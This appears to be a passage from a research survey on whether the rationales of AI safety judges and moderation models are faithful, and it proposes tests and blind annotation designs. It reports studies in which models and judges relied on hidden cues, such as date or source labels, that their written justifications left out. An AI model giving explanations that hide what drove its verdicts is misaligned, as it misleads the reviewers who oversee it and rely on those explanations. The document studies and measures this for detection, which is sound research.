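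If a judge reads a policy, researchers can delete a rule instead. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, models give a verdict and then copy out the policy passages behind it. Deleting a quoted passage and asking for the verdict again would show whether the verdict depended on that passage. DynaGuard would probably often fail this test, since in *LPG*'s experiment it usually kept flagging items after the relevant rule was deleted.

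### Changing the rationale

Na made two measurements to support the claim that a reasoning guard's rationales only justify its verdicts. When the guard wrote several new rationales for each input, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a linear probe to predict the verdict from the guard's internal state at the end of the rationale, then applied it to the state near the start. The probe's average confidence that an input was harmful was about 0.67 at both points.

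Neither measurement rules out that the rationale influences the verdict. The same guard wrote all the rationales, so most of them probably argued for the same verdict. The verdict would then stay the same whether or not it depended on the rationale. The average could also stay constant if individual items moved in opposite directions. Chegini and colleagues' Llama judge corrected most of its false alarms when it wrote rationales, so writing them changed many of its verdicts.

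Inserting a rationale for the wrong verdict is a better test. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) did this on a fact-checking task with LLaDA, a language model that can fill in missing words in any order. The researchers set the verdict to a wrong answer and had LLaDA write a justification for it. They then gave LLaDA that justification and had it fill in only the verdict, and its accuracy dropped to 57.3%.

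When LLaDA ran normally, however, it settled on a verdict within the first few steps, then wrote a justification and relied on it in later steps. Both sides of the argument about rationales can therefore be partly right. A rationale can affect the final verdict even when the model decided early and the rationale omits whatever produced that early decision.

Researchers can also cut a rationale short and then ask for the verdict, as Lanham and colleagues did in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). If the judge gives the same verdict after the first sentence of a rationale as after all ten, it probably didn't need the other nine to reach it.

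Another control is to substitute irrelevant text. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied guards that predict the consequences of an AI agent's next action and give the prediction to the agent as feedback. In tests with Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.46 points and lowered the task-completion score by 10.49 points. With inverted predictions, the agent scored 90.1 out of 100 for safety but only 13.7 for completing tasks. The agent may have done less because the feedback was confusing. Someone who looked only at the safety scores could have concluded that the content of the predictions made the agent safer.

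### Rationales written after the verdict

The optional rationale LR-Guard writes after its verdict could still be faithful if it accurately described the hidden states behind that verdict. Islam and colleagues compared these rationales with those that ARBITER, LR-Guard's teacher, wrote for the same requests. The average semantic similarity was 0.83 to 0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. This shows that LR-Guard can reproduce its teacher's arguments, but not that those arguments describe how LR-Guard reached its own verdict.

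A similar system for recognising emotions failed a more direct test. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) describes a model that explains its predictions by naming facial movements. When the researchers removed a movement from the model's internal representation, it disappeared from the explanation only 6% of the time. The model had learned which movements usually go with each emotion and named those. The researchers then changed the method so that removed movements were much less likely to appear in the explanation.

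*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) found a similar gap in explanations of computer code. The model's internal states contained the right information, and its short structured claims were correct, but the fluent prose around those claims described unrelated algorithms.

Researchers have already tested LR-Guard's verdicts by swapping its hidden states between two requests. They could do the same swap and check whether the written rationale changes to match.

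### Planting a cue

Researchers can also add a cue that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as a label identifying who wrote a text. They leave everything else the same and check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions the cue. If the verdict changes and the rationale doesn't mention the cue, the rationale has left out something that affected the verdict.

The best-known early work of this kind, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), found that models often relied on hidden cues that they left out of their written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the work to newer models built to reason at length. According to the summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), these models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

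Language models used as judges do the same. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled one of two answers as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels. On one dataset, this shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% towards whichever answer had the "new" label, and Gemini's by 4%. None of the justifications mentioned the labels.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that cues affected every model it tested. Gemma, Qwen and Llama models occasionally mentioned the cues they relied on. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini did so less often but were no less biased. A developer who uses a commercial model as a teacher therefore can't assume that its rationales are more faithful than those of an open model.

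A cue can also change the rationale without changing the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues had judges compare summaries written by language models with summaries from older software. The judges saw the true source labels, swapped labels, an uninformative badge or no labels at all. Where the verdict stayed the same with swapped labels, the researchers measured how far the explanation had moved:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e, e')}{2}$$

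Here $e$ and $e'$ are numerical representations of the explanations with and without the swapped labels, and a larger $\delta$ means a bigger change in the explanation's content. The judges often adapted their explanations to the labels and badges. They did this much less when they first wrote notes with quoted evidence, couldn't edit them afterwards, and had to base their scores on the notes alone.

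All three experiments on judges concern text quality, not harm. In a test of safety judges, the cue could be a username or a note that another reviewer has already approved the message. Researchers should count mentions of the cue only where it changed the verdict, because a rationale can reasonably omit a cue that had no effect.

### GuardReasoner's corrected labels

Liu and colleagues offer evidence that GuardReasoner's rationales help people find mistakes in test data. They sampled items where the judge's verdict differed from the dataset's label. Three annotators then relabelled these items after seeing the judge's verdict and explanation. The annotators agreed 93.8% of the time, and a majority vote settled the rest. The F1 scores before and after the corrections are below.

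| Judge | Harmful requests | Harmful replies | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.1 → 89.9 | 81.2 → 87.0 | 90.0 → 96.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.5 → 69.4 | 65.0 → 66.9 | 56.3 → 60.8 |

Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but this relabelling favours GuardReasoner even if every correction was right. The annotators reviewed only GuardReasoner's apparent errors, so each label they changed turned one of those errors into a correct answer. Llama Guard 3 gained from a change only where it had given the same verdict as GuardReasoner, and it lost where it had agreed with the original label. On OpenAI Moderation, Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 79.7 to 77.7 while GuardReasoner's rose from 72.0 to 83.4, which put GuardReasoner ahead.

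The annotators sided with the judge on roughly 40% to 50% of its apparent errors on requests. This estimate comes from the rise in F1 from 81.1 to 89.9. If a judge catches $h$ harmful items and makes $e$ errors, its F1 is $2h/(2h+e)$, so the rise means that $e/(2h)$ fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

Persuasion could produce the same result. Suppose a judge is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items and every original label is right. If its explanations persuade annotators to change the labels on 45 of those 100 items to match its verdicts, its measured accuracy rises from 90% to 94.5%, although the judge is no better. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule this out, because all three read the same explanation. Liu and colleagues call agreement with the judge's reasoning a "crude proxy" for explainability.

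### A blind version of the test

A blind test could separate label errors from persuasion:

1. Researchers mix the disputed items with items where the judge and the label agree, so that annotators can't tell which are in dispute.
2. They randomly assign annotators to three groups. One group sees only the message and the policy. Another also sees the judge's verdict and rationale. The last group instead sees the original label with an equally fluent rationale for it.
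3. They count how many of the disputed labels each group changes.

The following invented results, for 400 disputed items, show what each explanation predicts.

| What annotators see | Labels changed if the labels were mostly at fault | Labels changed if persuasion was mostly at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Message and policy | 180 | 60 |
| The judge's verdict and rationale as well | 190 | 180 |
| The original label and a rationale for it as well | 170 | 20 |

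A large difference between groups could mean that the rationale misled people, or that it explained something the blind group missed, such as a slang term. Specialists with time to look things up could settle a sample of the cases where the groups disagreed. Adding another group that saw the verdict without a rationale would show how much of the effect came from the verdict alone. Any corrected scores should use labels from people who hadn't seen the judge's output.

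### What rationales do to reviewers

An explanation helps reviewers if it makes them more likely to accept right verdicts than wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* studied this in fact-checking. People saw a model's verdict with an explanation, could look at the supporting evidence, and chose whether to accept the verdict. Explanations of the verdict and explanations of the model's uncertainty were about equally useful in all conditions. The study suggests easy access to the evidence may have made up for weaknesses in both. If so, a service may help its reviewers more by showing them the full conversation and the relevant rule than by improving the rationale.

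Even if rationales only make reviewers more trusting, they can appear to improve accuracy. The next table uses invented acceptance rates.

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept a right verdict | 85% | 95% |
| Reviewers accept a wrong verdict | 40% | 60% |
| Reviewers' accuracy if 90% of verdicts are right | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| Reviewers' accuracy if 4% of verdicts are right | 61% | 42% |

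These rationales would seem to help in a study where the judge is usually right, although reviewers would catch fewer of its mistakes. But reviewers of flagged messages may see mostly false alarms. In the earlier example with a million requests, only about 4% of the flags were right at a 1% false positive rate. With that mix, the same increase in trust would make reviewers much less accurate. A study for a moderation service should therefore use the mix of right and wrong flags that its reviewers see, and report separately how often they accept each kind.

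### When an unfaithful rationale is still useful

A rationale doesn't have to be faithful to improve training, since Wadhwa and colleagues saw gains even from scrambled rationales. A developer can measure these gains by testing the judge's verdicts on harms withheld from training, without trusting anything the judge writes. *JPO* found that badly made rationales can also make verdicts worse, which is another reason to run this test.

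Unfaithful rationales can help with audits too. Na accepts that a readable rationale is useful to an operator even if it doesn't change the verdict, and suggests pairing a label-only judge with a separate explanation when someone asks for one. This works if the reviewer can check the explanation independently. For example, if a rationale points to the line in a long log where an agent copied a private file, the reviewer can read that line and confirm the violation, whatever caused the judge to flag the log.

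*ConsisGuard* reports lower F1 on items where the rationale fitted the policy and verdict poorly, so an operator could also have a person review those items first.

An unfaithful rationale doesn't help anyone predict how the judge will treat the next message or tell whether it relies on something it shouldn't. A judge that flagged posts in one dialect more often could give a plausible reason each time, and a reviewer who read the posts one by one might never notice the bias. Researchers could find it by rewriting posts in another dialect without changing their meaning and comparing the verdicts.

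Researchers can also estimate directly how much each word contributed to a verdict. Dhara and Sheth (2026, *Beyond Accuracy*) did this for a label-only classifier of online comments, using two standard methods. One mostly highlighted explicit words, while the other gave weight to more of the context. Dhara and Sheth recommend such explanations for diagnosing a classifier's failures, not for making it more accurate.
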